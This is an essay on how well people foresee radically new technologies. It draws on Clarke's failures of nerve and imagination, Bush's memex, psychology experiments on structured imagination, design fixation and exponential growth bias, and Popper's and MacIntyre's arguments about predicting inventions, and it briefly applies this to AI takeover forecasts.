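# How well people foresee technologies unlike the ones they know

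## What it means to foresee a new technology

Technology forecasting means describing machines and methods before anyone has built them. In the thirteenth century, the English friar Roger Bacon expected large ships that one man could steer, carriages that moved without animals, and a flying instrument in which a seated man would beat the air with artificial wings. The British science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke quoted this passage in *Profiles of the Future* (1962), a book about the limits of the possible, and remarked that everything in it had come true (the chapter appears at length in Fabius Maximus' *Arthur C. Clarke*). Clarke was almost right. Bacon foresaw that people would fly in machines, but he borrowed the flapping wings from birds, and airliners don't fly that way.

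Strictly, a forecast is a claim that could prove false by a stated date, such as "A rocket will hit the Moon by 1959", so readers can check it when that date arrives. A scenario is a story of how events might unfold, and its author need not believe it will happen. It is harder to check, because its author can always defend it as one possibility among several.

Either can concern an improved version of a known device, such as a faster steamship, or a radically new technology, meaning one that works on a principle or does a job that no device of the forecaster's time shared. Clarke had a test for new principles. He suggested that Archimedes, Leonardo da Vinci, Galileo and Benjamin Franklin would soon see how a diesel engine or a helicopter worked, but could not understand a nuclear reactor or a radar set because they had no concept of atomic fission or an electron beam. The definition here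 is a little wider than Clarke's test because it also includes new jobs. Archimedes might have understood a helicopter, but it would still have been radically new to him because nothing in his world carried people through the air.

### Four parts that can fail separately

A forecast of a technology can cover up to four things: its function (the job it does), its mechanism (how it does that job), its arrival date, and its social consequences (what people do differently once they have it). A forecaster can be right about some of these and wrong about others. Roger Bacon, for example, correctly predicted flying machines but wrongly expected them to fly by flapping their wings.

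Even people who understand a technology well can misjudge when it will arrive. In his first novel, *Prelude to Space*, written in 1947, Clarke put the first rocket impact on the Moon in 1959, crewed satellites in 1970 and a Moon landing in 1978. He recalled these guesses in a later introduction to *Profiles of the Future*, excerpted from the 1999 edition in *Quotes* (Arsov, 2025). The first date was exact. The other two were nine years too late, and Clarke noted that most people in 1947 had thought them wildly optimistic.

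Foreseeing a technology's consequences is different from foreseeing the technology itself. In *Expected and Unexpected Inventions*, on The Technium, Kevin Kelly credits Clarke with observing that the car was easy to imagine, since anyone could picture a carriage without a horse, but that it was hard to imagine a world where everyone owned a car, with its vast parking lots and drive-through services.

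### The memex

Vannevar Bush was an American engineer who ran the US Office of Scientific Research and Development during the Second World War. As the war ended, he argued in *As We May Think* (1945) that scientists were publishing far more than anyone could find again. Gregor Mendel's laws of genetics, he pointed out, had been lost for a generation because the paper did not reach the few people able to use it. Bush put much of the blame on indexing. A library files each item in one place, under a letter or a number, and the reader has to work down through the subclasses to find it and then back out to look for the next, whereas the mind moves from one thing to another by association.

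Bush's remedy was an imaginary desk that he named the memex, with slanting translucent screens on top, a keyboard, and some buttons and levers. One end held the owner's books, letters and notes on microfilm, photographic film that stores pages at a tiny size. He assumed that film would soon shrink a page by a factor of 100 in each direction, cutting its area by a factor of 10,000. At that scale the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* would fit in a matchbox, and a library of a million volumes would fit in one end of a desk.

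The owner typed a book's code to bring up its title page on a screen, then pushed a lever to turn the pages. To link two documents, he brought them up side by side and tapped a key. The machine then marked each film with a pattern of dots that gave the other document's index number and that a photocell could read. After that, whenever one document was on the screen, he could press a button to call up the other. A chain of such links made a "trail", which the owner could name, follow again years later, or copy for a friend.

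The function Bush predicted came true to a striking degree. People now store, search and link documents on a scale well beyond what he described, and the links in a web page serve much the same purpose as his trails. However, Barnet (2008), in *The Technical Evolution of Vannevar Bush's Memex*, cites Linda C. Smith's survey of decades of later articles, which found general agreement that modern hypertext (text with links in it) goes back to Bush's essay. If the people who built hypertext had read Bush, he partly caused what he foresaw, and the match is weaker evidence of foresight than it looks.

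Bush did not foresee the mechanism. Nobody ever built a memex, and the machines that now do its job contain no microfilm. He had some warning about microfilm from the Comparator, a code-breaking machine he had developed for the US Navy in the late 1930s. Barnet traces the memex's design to this machine. Microfilm proved too fragile for the Comparator because it tore easily and light and heat damaged it. The team switched to punched paper tape, which also caused problems, and the finished machine would not start when the Navy unpacked it in Washington. Bush liked microfilm, as many people did in that decade, and he still put it at the centre of the memex.

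Bush described better parts in the same essay. He expected the calculating machines of the future to be electrical, at least a hundred times faster than those of 1945, and able to follow stored instructions. For department-store accounts he suggested record cards that held their data as magnetic dots on a steel sheet, and he discussed television screens at some length. Electronic switching, magnetic storage and a screen are much of what a desktop computer needs. But Bush proposed electronics for arithmetic and film for documents, and did not combine these parts.

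Vannevar Bush gave no date for the memex, so by the strict definition it is a scenario, and nobody can say whether it came early or late.

Bush's record on predicting consequences is mixed. He pictured lawyers, patent attorneys, physicians and chemists calling up the whole literature of their fields at a desk, which is roughly how they now work. He also expected a new profession of "trail blazers", who would make useful paths through the mass of published material. He mostly missed the public side. Owners of his device could copy trails for friends and buy encyclopedias with trails already in them, so *The granddaddy of them all?*, an essay on the memex and the web, slightly overstates the case when it describes a highly personal machine whose owner built a network for private use. But every exchange in Bush's account involves physically passing on a reel of film, and nothing in it resembles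 millions of strangers linking to one another's pages.

The memex also shows that one device can be radically new in one respect and ordinary in another. Its linking was new, and that is the part that lasted. Searching microfilm by machine was already an old idea in 1945. Emanuel Goldberg held a US patent on it from 1931, of which Bush seems to have been unaware, according to Micro-Histories' *Memory expanded*. Bush called the storage and retrieval side of the desk "conventional, except for the projection forward of present-day mechanisms and gadgetry".

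Bush deliberately used only known parts. He conceded that some unknown invention might speed up progress as violently as the radio valve had, but he thought that prophecy founded on the unknown was "only a doubly involved guess". He used microfilm to persuade readers that the job could be done, and he could drop it without giving up that claim once engineers found another way to do the job.

### Clarke's two failures

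Clarke was more interested in people who had said something could not be done. He sorted them into two groups in "Hazards of Prophecy", the part of *Profiles of the Future* that Toffler reprinted in his anthology *The Futurists* (1972).

In a failure of nerve, the forecaster has all the relevant facts but refuses to accept what they imply. Clarke's best example is Professor A. W. Bickerton, who tried in 1926 to prove that no rocket could reach the Moon. Bickerton calculated that a gram of matter moving fast enough to escape the Earth carries energy equal to 15,180 calories, while a gram of nitroglycerine, the most violent explosive he knew of, yields fewer than 1,500. He concluded that the scheme was impossible because the explosive could not lift even itself. His arithmetic was correct, but he had picked the wrong fuel. Kerosene burned with liquid oxygen gives more energy for its weight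 than nitroglycerine, as the rocket pioneers had already pointed out. He had also overlooked that the fuel does not need to escape, since it can burn close to the Earth and pass its energy to a small payload. In 1959 a Soviet rocket burned several hundred tons of propellant and delivered half a ton to the Moon.

The astronomer Simon Newcomb made a similar mistake about aeroplanes. He argued that no combination of known materials, machines and forces could carry a man long distances through the air. He allowed that some wholly new discovery might do it, and he wrote a novel in which antigravity made it possible. Newcomb could imagine the function, flight, but he wrongly thought it needed an exotic mechanism, when a petrol engine and wings were enough.

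In December 1945, five months after his memex essay, Vannevar Bush told a Senate committee that an accurate 3,000-mile rocket carrying an atomic bomb was impossible "for many years", and that the public should leave it out of their thinking. The early bomb weighed five tons, so the rocket would have to weigh about 200 tons, compared with 14 for the German V-2. As a result, the Americans largely dropped long-range rockets for almost five years, which Clarke called the greatest failure of nerve in history. The Soviets built the rocket and used it to launch the first satellite in 1957.

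Clarke is probably too hard on Bush. Bush said "many years" without giving a number, and twelve years might qualify. By Clarke's own account, physicists then found ways to make warheads five times lighter, so the Soviet forces no longer needed such a giant rocket by the time theirs was ready. Bush's worst mistake was advising people to stop thinking about long-range rockets.

Clarke considers a failure of imagination more forgivable. The forecaster reasons correctly from the known facts but does not allow that a crucial fact might still be undiscovered. In 1835 the philosopher Auguste Comte declared that nobody could ever learn what the stars are made of. Within decades he was proved wrong by the spectroscope, which identifies chemical elements from the light they give off. The physicist Ernest Rutherford mocked the idea of harnessing the energy of the atom. He had not allowed for a nuclear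 reaction that releases more energy than it takes to start. In 1942, five years after his death, a team in Chicago ran the first chain reaction.

People who expected nuclear energy to be released did little better than the doubters at foreseeing how it would be done. In the version of his text that Fabius Maximus reproduces, Clarke wrote that right up to 1940 these people almost certainly pictured elaborate electrical atom-smashers. He added that nearly all scientists would have laughed at the idea of releasing the energy by bringing two pieces of metal together, which is how an early atomic bomb worked.

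Clarke collected famous mistakes but did not count the occasions when an expert said "impossible" and was right, so his cases cannot show how often experts err. Sorting the mistakes also depends on hindsight, because no one knows until later which facts were vital. At least one of his examples is unreliable. Clarke emphasized the case of Richard Woolley, an Astronomer Royal who supposedly dismissed space travel as "utter bilge" in 1956. Arsov notes that Woolley had apparently been talking about sensational newspaper coverage, and that Clarke later admitted the misquotation. Clarke's account is still useful as a description of two ways to go wrong. In both, the forecaster says something cannot be done because he is thinking only of a mechanism that cannot do it.

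### The expected and the unexpected

Clarke also drew up two lists, with sixteen entries each in the 1999 edition. The expected things were ones that people had talked about for hundreds or thousands of years:

- automobiles, flying machines, steam engines, submarines, spaceships and telephones
- death rays, transmutation, artificial life, immortality, invisibility, levitation and teleportation
- telepathy, communication with the dead, and observing the past and the future

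The unexpected things all existed by the time he wrote, and to his knowledge nobody had foreseen any of them much in advance:

- X-rays, nuclear energy, radio and television, electronics, transistors, photography and sound recording
- quantum mechanics, relativity, lasers, superconductors and atomic clocks
- carbon dating, finding out what the stars are made of, detecting invisible planets, and the charged layers around the Earth

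Most of the expected entries are functions that people had long wished for, such as flying, travelling under water, speaking at a distance and never dying. The unexpected entries are mostly principles, discoveries, or devices based on them. Some entries on the two lists seem to be the same thing described in two ways. People had long imagined a death ray without anyone foreseeing the laser. For centuries alchemists wanted to turn one element into another, but they never suspected that the atomic nucleus held usable energy. Photography and sound recording are exceptions, because they are functions as much as principles, yet Clarke found no one who had asked for them early.

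Clarke's lists are limited evidence. Kelly, in The Technium, knew of no data behind them and thought Clarke had sorted the entries by whether a great mind of the past would find the invention baffling. Clarke's stated criterion was whether anyone had foreseen the invention, and the two tests can give different results. The expected list also mixes real inventions with things nobody has achieved, such as teleportation and talking to the dead. Naming a function early is easy when the forecaster may name everything that people have ever wanted.

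### The question for AI

The same four parts apply to forecasts about artificial intelligence. A large language model (LLM) is an AI system trained first to predict text and then, usually, to follow instructions, reason and use tools. The chatbot ChatGPT runs on LLMs.

In a takeover scenario, AI systems gain control of the world against human wishes. In some of these scenarios, the systems are descendants of today's language models, with similar training and weaknesses. Such scenarios involve assumptions about how the systems will work as well as what they will do.

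Forecasters usually get the mechanism wrong, but a forecast can survive that error if its conclusion doesn't depend on the mechanism. Bush expected linked documents to be stored on microfilm, and his main idea survived because linking documents never depended on film. Bickerton's proof failed because it depended on nitroglycerine and on the assumption that the fuel itself had to escape the Earth. An AI takeover scenario could resemble either case, depending on how much of it requires the AI to be a language model. Someone who confidently argues that AI will never take over because language models cannot plan, or cannot learn on the job, has also assumed a mechanism, and has to explain why no other design would do better.

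## Why imagined futures resemble the present

Vannevar Bush put microfilm in the memex because he wanted to argue from parts that already existed. Many people imagine futures made of familiar parts without meaning to, sometimes even while trying not to. Psychologists have found four habits of mind that could explain this, and the political scientist William Ascher described a fifth cause, which affects organisations as well as individuals. The evidence is uneven, and little of it comes from people forecasting technology.

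### Animals for another planet

In experiments published in 1994, the psychologist Thomas Ward asked college students to imagine a planet elsewhere in the galaxy, very different from Earth, and to draw and describe an animal that lived there. Most drew animals with eyes, legs, and matching left and right sides.

Ward called this structured imagination. In his account, people who invent an animal start from animals they know and change some of the details, so the new creature keeps the rest. When Ward told students that the creature had feathers, they were more likely to give it wings and a beak. A forecaster who borrows one part of a known machine may likewise bring in the others without noticing.

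Other researchers found the same pattern with objects. When Rubin and Kontis asked people in 1983 to design new coins, the designs closely resembled existing ones. Ward, Patterson and colleagues studied tools and fruit as well as animals in *The role of graded category structure in imaginative thought*. Some participants listed all the animals, tools and fruit they could think of, which measured how readily each example came to mind. Others then invented new ones for an imaginary planet, and they tended to start from the examples that had come to mind most readily for the first group.

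That result is more relevant to technology than the animals are. If it also applies to forecasters, the machines they use every day will shape the machines they imagine, even when a less familiar device would be a better guide. The memex would be consistent with this, since Bush knew about magnetic recording but had spent years on a microfilm machine, and he based the memex on microfilm.

*The Role of Imagination in Exemplar Generation* criticises these experiments for using prompts that themselves bring familiar examples to mind. A student asked to imagine an "animal" may try to draw something that others will recognise as one, and a thinking cloud of gas would look like a wrong answer. The researchers therefore used a category of abstract shapes instead. The criticism is fair when the drawings are used to study the limits of imagination. It matters less for forecasting, because a question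 about "the computer of 2050" also brings today's computers to mind.

Hybrids are harder for Ward to explain. Shen and Gil (2023), in *How to Build a Hybrid*, point out that a centaur does not come from any single familiar creature. But they argue that people don't combine creatures freely either. They find that hybrids follow five abstract patterns, which concern such things as parts, symmetry and the body's orientation. On this view, people can imagine creatures unlike any they know but still give them the same general layout.

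### Design fixation

Ward's students drew on what they remembered, but engineers usually have the current product in front of them. In 1991 David Jansson and Steven Smith reported how seeing an existing solution just before starting work affects designers. They called the effect design fixation and defined it as "a blind adherence to a set of ideas or concepts" that limits what a designer comes up with (quoted in *Where next for fixation*, 2017).

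In the design fixation experiments, student designers worked alone to design a bicycle rack for a car, a measuring cup for blind people, or a disposable coffee cup that would not spill. Everyone received a written brief, and some also received a picture of an existing solution with deliberate flaws, including features that contradicted the brief. An anonymous outline of the paper, 导图社区's *Design fixation*, lists 31 final-year mechanical engineering students in one of the experiments, 15 without the picture and 16 with it.

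To measure copying on the bicycle rack, Jansson and Smith counted designs that sat on top of the car, used suction cups or had rails for the tyres. On all three problems, students who had seen a picture tended to repeat its main features, even when told to avoid particular features. The deliberate flaws make the experiment persuasive, because reusing a good idea is sensible but students had no reason to reuse a fault that the brief ruled out.

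Later results are mixed. Engineering academics who teach design also copied an example in one experiment, and only partly noticed that they were doing it, so training does not remove the effect. But Purcell and Gero found in 1996 that industrial designers did not copy in the way that mechanical engineers did. Researchers also disagree about the cause. *Exposure effects in design idea generation*, which followed sixteen senior mechanical engineering students as they worked, raises the question of whether designers unconsciously conform to an example or whether its features were likely to turn up anyway. If a suction cup is one of the first things most people would try, finding one in a student's sketch is weak evidence that the student copied it from the example. A control group partly solves this problem, but with about fifteen people in each group, a few sketches can change the result substantially.

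People who wrote about future transport in 1900 had seen trains and carriages but never an aeroplane. In laboratory studies, people fixate on a picture they saw minutes earlier, so a lifetime with one kind of machine could well have a larger effect, though nobody has run that experiment.

### A list with branches missing

A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the possible causes of a failure into branches. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) drew several for a car that fails to start. The full version had seven main branches: the battery, the starting system, the ignition, the fuel system, other engine problems, vandalism, and "all other problems". People who saw it imagined 100 such failures and divided them among the branches.

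One group of students saw a full tree diagram of the causes of car failure. They put 7.8% of failures under "all other problems" and another 39% under the starting system, the ignition and vandalism. The researchers removed those three branches from the tree they showed a second group. Cars still fail for the missing reasons, so the second group should have put 46.8% of failures under "all other problems". They put 14.0% there, which means they moved about a sixth of the missing failures to that category and spread the rest across the causes they could still see.

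Experience helped, but not enough. Heuer (1999) describes the experiment in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, a book the CIA published for its analysts. In his account, experienced mechanics who saw a diagram that left out the starter motor raised their estimate for "all other problems" by only half as much as they should have.

Fischhoff and colleagues also found that people judged a cause more important when the researchers drew it as two branches instead of one. A longer list therefore does not automatically produce a fairer estimate, because the total for any cause depends partly on how finely it is divided. The researchers compared the groups with each other, not with repair records, so the experiment shows that people's estimates were inconsistent but not which group was more accurate.

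Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, took the basic effect as established and tested three explanations for it. The first, availability, is that people do not think of a cause unless they see it. The second, ambiguity, is that a reader may file a dead starter motor under "battery" if the tree has no better branch. The third, credibility, is that readers trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important. Trusting an expert's diagram of a car is sensible, since experts know why cars fail. Nobody has that kind of knowledge of future inventions, so a forecaster who makes the same mistake about them can't justify it by trusting the list.

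Another reason to expect worse results outside the laboratory is that the mechanics had met every missing cause at work and only had to remember it. Someone in 1850 listing ways to send a message across an ocean could have named ships and cables, but not radio, which had not been invented. He could only have allowed for methods he couldn't name, and the experiment suggests that he would have allowed too little for them.

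### Compound growth

Suppose a quantity doubles every year, but a forecaster assumes it will keep growing by the same amount as in the first year. After two years he predicts 3 times the starting amount, which is close to the actual 4 times. After five years he predicts 6 times, and the actual figure is 32. After ten years he predicts 11 times, about 1% of the actual 1,024.

People tend to underestimate exponential growth, a tendency psychologists call exponential growth bias. In a 1975 study by Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria, participants saw a pollution index for five successive years, with the values 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148, and intuitively predicted its value five years after the last one. Each value is roughly 2.7 times the one before, so continuing the pattern gives about 22,000, while adding the last year's increase each time gives only 613. Teichman and Zamir (2022) report that 90%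 of participants gave less than half the correct answer and two-thirds gave less than a tenth.

The 90% figure is less damning than it sounds, because even someone who understands compounding can miss by a wide margin when the series is short and rounded. If he takes his growth rate from the first step, 3 to 7, he predicts about 10,200, which is less than half the correct answer. The other figure is much harder to explain this way. To predict less than a tenth of the correct answer, a person would have to assume that the index grows less than 1.72-fold a year, when it grew at least 2.3-fold in every year shown.

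Wagenaar and Sagaria fitted a simple model to the answers. The true series is *y* = e^(*bx*), where *x* is the number of years and *b* sets the growth rate, so the value multiplies by e^*b* each year. People behaved as though the yearly multiplier were *α*e^(*βb*), with *α* at 1 or slightly above and *β* usually below 0.2. In the pollution series, where *b* is 1, an *α* of 1 and a *β* of 0.2 give a multiplier of 1.22 instead of 2.72, and a five-year prediction of about 400 instead of about 22,000. So people do assume that growth compounds at a constant rate, but the rate they use is far too low.

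Wagenaar and Timmers (1978) stated their main finding in their paper's title, *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points*. People did much better when the series was inverted. In *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, Timmers and Wagenaar (1977) showed people figures that fell where the originals rose, such as 22,026, then 8,103, 2,981, 1,097 and 403. The correct value five years later is 3, and with series like this about a quarter of participants matched the statistical standard. Technology forecasters can often choose between rising and falling figures, since the same progress can be expressed as more calculations per dollar or fewer dollars per calculation. The experiment suggests that the falling price is easier to extrapolate.

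Researchers have reproduced this bias more often than any of the other effects here, including outside the laboratory. In March 2020, during constant news coverage of the coronavirus, Lammers and colleagues asked Americans how many cases there had been on each of the previous five days (*Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, 2020). The average answers formed almost a straight line. People guessed too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and they underestimated the growth over the period by 45.7%.

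People seem to struggle with compounding, not with reading trends in general. Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022), in *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, tested 521 people and found that they extended straight-line trends accurately and with little bias. *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases* cites evidence of exponential growth bias even in people with an advanced education in mathematics, and *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* cites evidence of it in political decision makers.

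People underestimate exponential growth when they rely on intuition, but arithmetic can correct the error. In the 1975 experiments, explaining exponential growth did not improve people's answers. Lammers and colleagues had more success when they took people through the calculation in steps. *Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti‐Corona Measures* describes this method, which its researchers later tried on political science students. A professional with a spreadsheet will not get 11 when the answer is 1,024, but may still decide that 1,024 cannot be right. Timmers and Wagenaar expected many readers to disbelieve the correct answer for their rising series, even with it printed next to the series.

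It is sometimes reasonable to doubt that exponential growth will continue. Many things that grow exponentially for a while later level off, as an epidemic does when it runs short of people to infect. Someone who has often seen this happen may lower their estimates for every steep curve, and some psychologists think this habit explains part of the bias. But it doesn't explain the coronavirus answers, because those people were estimating figures for days that had already passed.

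### Assumption drag

Professional forecasting organisations have data, staff and time to check their calculations, but they can still go wrong by keeping an outdated assumption. In *Forecasting: An Appraisal for Policy-Makers and Planners* (1978), Ascher compared decades of American forecasts of population, the economy, energy, transport and technology with what then happened. He concluded that accuracy depended less on how sophisticated the method was than on the core assumptions behind the forecast. He called the continued use of a core assumption after evidence has shown it to be out of date "assumption drag".

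Forecasters of the American birth rate repeatedly assumed that recent rates would continue. In the mid-1930s, American women were having little more than two children each, and demographers forecast continued low fertility. When births rose sharply in the 1940s, many forecasters treated the rise as a temporary effect of the war and kept assuming small families as the baby boom continued. They eventually adopted the higher rates. Births per woman then peaked at about 3.7 in 1957, but forecasters in the 1960s still assumed large families when the rate was already well below its peak and falling.

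The demographers had some reason to wait before revising their assumptions. Two or three years of unusual birth rates may be a blip, and a forecaster who rebuilt his model for every blip would also do badly. Ascher also blamed specialisation. An expert on electricity demand who needs a population figure takes it from an existing report, and has no reason to know that demographers have begun to doubt the assumption behind it. His forecast can then rely on that assumption after the demographers have dropped it.

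*What we got wrong*, published by the European Union's foreign-policy research institute (EUISS), mostly covers other people's failed predictions. The main exception is *Global Trends to 2030*, an EU report from 2012, which predicted that conditions would become more favourable to democracy and fundamental rights and that the internet would increasingly become an area of free expression. The report was written just after the Arab Spring, and the institute thinks its predictions were based on the mood of 2011, mistaken for a trend, and on a good deal of hope.

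A case closer to Ascher's is the US National Intelligence Council's forecast in 2000 that Russia's position in the world would go on declining until 2015. The institute attributes this forecast partly to the outlook of the 1990s and partly to the American government's loss of much of its expertise on Russia after the Cold War. If that is right, the assumption lasted partly because the people most likely to challenge it had left.

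The review itself contains a probable example of assumption drag. Its author rejects predictions that computers would take over translation, arguing that translation will always need a human because computers lack cultural awareness, humour and creativity. That was a fair description of the translation software of the late 2010s, but the author treated the limits of that software as limits on machine translation in general. Language models have since come to translate idioms and jokes in everyday use without a human translator.

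These cases are stronger evidence than the experiments in one way, because Ascher and the institute studied real forecasts by professionals with reputations at stake. But they are weaker in another, because both studies worked backwards from the outcome. Until the results come in, nobody can distinguish an assumption that a forecaster has kept too long from one he is right to keep. A fair test would also count the times when forecasters kept an old assumption through a few odd years and were right.

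### From the laboratory to the forecast

Almost none of the people in the experiments were predicting a technology. Ward's students made up their animals, so their answers could not be wrong, and Jansson and Smith asked for a coffee cup design for the present day. Only the number-series task required a forecast that the researchers could check, and they chose those numbers to follow a rule. Real data series on a new technology are short and noisy, and no rule guarantees that their trends will continue.

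Most participants in these experiments were students who worked alone for a short time. Forecasters can take months, read widely and argue with colleagues, which might weaken the effects. The effects also appeared among mechanics, design teachers and people with mathematical training, which suggests that expertise alone does not remove them. But the mechanics were experts in cars, a technology that already exists. None of the experiments tested professional technology forecasters on technologies they did not know, so the size of the effects among forecasters is unknown.

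The old predictions that people like to quote may also exaggerate how closely imagined futures resembled their own time. Collectors of failed forecasts look for funny ones, and a forecast full of period detail is funnier than one that was wrong in a dull way. Writers also have to be understood, and a magazine article about a machine unlike anything its readers have seen is hard to write and harder to sell. An author might therefore describe familiar devices in print while privately expecting something stranger.

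The EU institute instead concludes from its own collection that people find it easier to think up new developments than to anticipate how others will respond to them. It mentions Google Glass, internet-connected spectacles that worked but that few people wanted, and text messaging, a side feature of mobile phones that became an instant success. The point about users is a good one, but the institute deliberately limited its review to events that forecasters expected and that failed to arrive, leaving out those they missed. This excludes most of the cases that would show people failing to think of something.

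### Timid forecasts and forecasts wrong in form

A forecast can be very bold and still resemble its own time. The EU institute quotes a science editor of the *New York Times* who predicted in about 1950 that chemical factories would turn discarded table linen and rayon underwear into sweets by 2000. In 1966 *Time* magazine expected people at the turn of the millennium to travel by ballistic missile. Both predictions put an impressive technology of the day to a new use, and both were wrong about the form the future would take.

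Structured imagination and design fixation can be expected to lead people to imagine even enormously capable machines as built from familiar parts. Roger Bacon, for example, gave his flying machine flapping wings. These two causes make a forecast too cautious only when the forecaster also asks whether the familiar parts could do the job, finds that they could not, and declares the job impossible. Bickerton did this with his nitroglycerine rocket, and Clarke's two failures consist largely of such cases.

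People who overlook some of the ways something could happen will underestimate its likelihood, and if they overlook some of the ways a project could fail, they will be too confident that it will succeed. An engineer who thinks of four routes to a working fusion reactor and four obstacles on each could make both mistakes by missing other routes and other obstacles.

Exponential growth bias has the most consistent direction. While growth continues, it makes forecasts too low or dates too late. If growth stops, a forecaster who extended the trend can be further from the truth than one who distrusted it. Straight-line projections can also overshoot. The EU institute cites a calculation in a 1983 article that, at the pace of 1960 to 1980, American wives aged 25 to 44 would within fifteen years be in paid work or looking for it at the same rate as married men, 97.1%. According to the institute,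 the share of married women in work levelled off at about 60% in the early 1990s.

Assumption drag can make a forecast too high or too low. Demographers' population forecasts were too low in the 1940s because they still assumed small families, and too high in the 1960s because they still assumed large ones. A reader who finds an old assumption in a forecast therefore needs to know what has changed since to tell which way the forecast will miss.

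## Whether an invention can be predicted before it is made

The philosopher Karl Popper argued that nobody can know today what people will only discover tomorrow. If he was right, this limits even forecasters who calculate compound growth instead of guessing it, avoid modeling future machines on the ones they use, and check their old assumptions every year. Some failures to foresee an invention would then be nobody's fault.

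### Popper's argument

Popper set out the argument in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). By historicism he meant the belief that history follows laws from which people can work out where it is heading, as Marxists claimed to do for the fall of capitalism. *Can we predict the future course of history?*, a blog post that quotes the preface at length, gives his five steps. In outline they are:

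1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. Therefore no scientific theory of historical development can serve as a basis for predicting history.
5. Therefore historicists are attempting something impossible, and historicism "collapses".

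The argument depends almost entirely on step 2, which Popper defended by saying that, if human knowledge grows at all, "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". Someone who fully understood a discovery before its predicted date, and had good reason to believe it, would already have made it.

Popper admitted that this remark was not a proof. He said he had a proof elsewhere that no scientific predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods, and he eventually published it in *The Open Universe* (1982). An outsider might still predict those results, as a teacher can often tell which mistake a pupil is about to make. But Popper applied the result to whole societies, and humanity as a whole has no outsider who could make the prediction.

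Step 3 is broader than Popper intended. He added that he had refuted historical prediction only to the extent that the growth of knowledge may influence events. Economists, for instance, could still test a theory by predicting what would happen under certain conditions. Some readers missed this restriction. Popper's publisher, Routledge, quotes Samuel Brittan as saying that the book "puts paid to all attempts at futurology".

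Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that step 2 is true only because Popper defines future knowledge as what people will know later but don't know now. The essay compares him to a professor who tells his class that they won't know all the answers in an exam, because nobody can know the answer to a question he doesn't know the answer to. The professor's reason is true, but it doesn't show that the exam contains any such questions.

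Popper has a partial defence, because he wrote "if" human knowledge grows, and the history of science makes it very likely that it will. Mises Wire agrees. But the objection does show that step 2 is of little use to a forecaster, because it holds whether people can predict most of the next fifty years of science or hardly any of it. Suppose someone in 1900 had good grounds for predicting a result that scientists accepted in 1950. On Popper's definition, the result was already knowledge in 1900, so it is not an exception to step 2.

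Ignorance of some future discoveries does not make everything else unpredictable. Mises Wire points out that even if Popper is right, Marxists could still know that capitalism was doomed. The obvious reply is that an unforeseen discovery might save it. McDonough makes the general point in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"* that unforeseeable advances might upset any prediction about human development. But that only makes such predictions risky, not impossible.

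### MacIntyre's wheel

In *After Virtue* (1981), the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre gives a more vivid version, which he credits to Popper. Two people in the Old Stone Age are discussing the future, and one predicts that someone will invent the wheel within ten years. The other asks what a wheel is. The first man describes, with difficulty, a rim, spokes, a hub and perhaps an axle, then stops, aghast, when he realizes that nobody is going to invent the wheel because he has just invented it.

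MacIntyre generalises this to any invention that consists essentially in working out a radically new concept. To predict the invention, a forecaster has to say what it is, which means working out the concept now. MacIntyre calls predicting such an innovation "conceptually incoherent". His version is in one way stronger than Popper's remark about knowledge, because it also rules out guessing. People can guess at something they don't know, but they can't guess that someone will invent the wheel if they have no idea what a wheel is.

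MacIntyre argues that the concept of a flying machine is new but not *radically* new, because anyone who knows about birds and machines can combine the two ideas. This is his reply to the objection that people imagined flying machines, from the myth of Icarus to Jules Verne, long before anyone built an aeroplane. By his standard, a technology can do a job that no device has done before and still not be radically new. He also says that his argument is about prediction on rational grounds, not mere foretelling.

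MacIntyre gives no test for telling a combination of old ideas from a radically new one. Even the wheel may be a combination, since someone who had rolled a heavy stone over logs and seen a stick turn in a hole had most of what he needed to imagine it. Without a test, it is tempting to wait and then classify an idea as a combination or as radically new according to whether people foresaw it.

The philosopher Nicholas Rescher points out in *The problem of future knowledge* (2012) that the ancients knew swords well but did not know that a sword contains carbon or conducts electricity. They could not have understood either fact even if someone had told them, because they lacked the concepts.

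The wheel story also treats having an idea as the same thing as making it work. After his speech, the Stone Age man can still predict that somebody will build a usable wheel within ten years, because someone still has to find suitable wood, cut it round and stop the axle from breaking. Vannevar Bush described the memex in detail, but nobody ever built one. MacIntyre's argument therefore applies to first conceiving an invention, not to the years of work that may follow.

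MacIntyre also offers a less convincing argument from mathematics. He imagines a computer program that picks out some formulas that nobody has yet proved or disproved but that someone will prove within ten years. He says that a theorem of the logician Alonzo Church makes such a program impossible, and that the future of mathematics is therefore unpredictable as a matter of logic. But Church's theorem shows only that, in any system rich enough to express arithmetic, no procedure can correctly sort every formula into the provable and the unprovable. A program that has to find only some provable formulas is easy to write. It could list correct additions of numbers so long that nobody has ever added them, and its owner could publish the proofs within the ten years.

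### Naming the job and leaving the mechanism blank

Suppose the Stone Age man had instead predicted that within ten years one person would be able to move a load that now takes four. His listener would have understood him at once, and the man would not have invented anything, because he would have predicted a function without specifying a mechanism. A wheel could make the prediction come true, but so could a sledge, a raft or a trained ox.

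MacIntyre's own example about decisions explains the logic behind this. A chess player knows that he and his identical twin always make the same move in the same endgame. While he is deciding whether to move his knight or his bishop, someone tells him that his brother faced this position yesterday. He can now predict that he will make the same move as his brother, but he still can't predict which piece he will move. MacIntyre concludes that whether a person can predict his own choice depends on how he describes it.

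MacIntyre does not apply this point to inventions, but it fits them well. "Whatever lets one person move a four-man load" and "the wheel" may turn out to describe the same thing, but people can use only the first description before someone has thought of a wheel.

In *Predicting the Future* (1998), Rescher asked why people can predict some things and not others. In his 2012 paper, he sees no inherent problem in predicting that scientists will make a certain discovery, but he thinks they cannot predict its nature, because if they could, they could make the discovery themselves. For instance, he is confident that future science will predict and control nature better than ours does, and equally confident that nobody can now know how.

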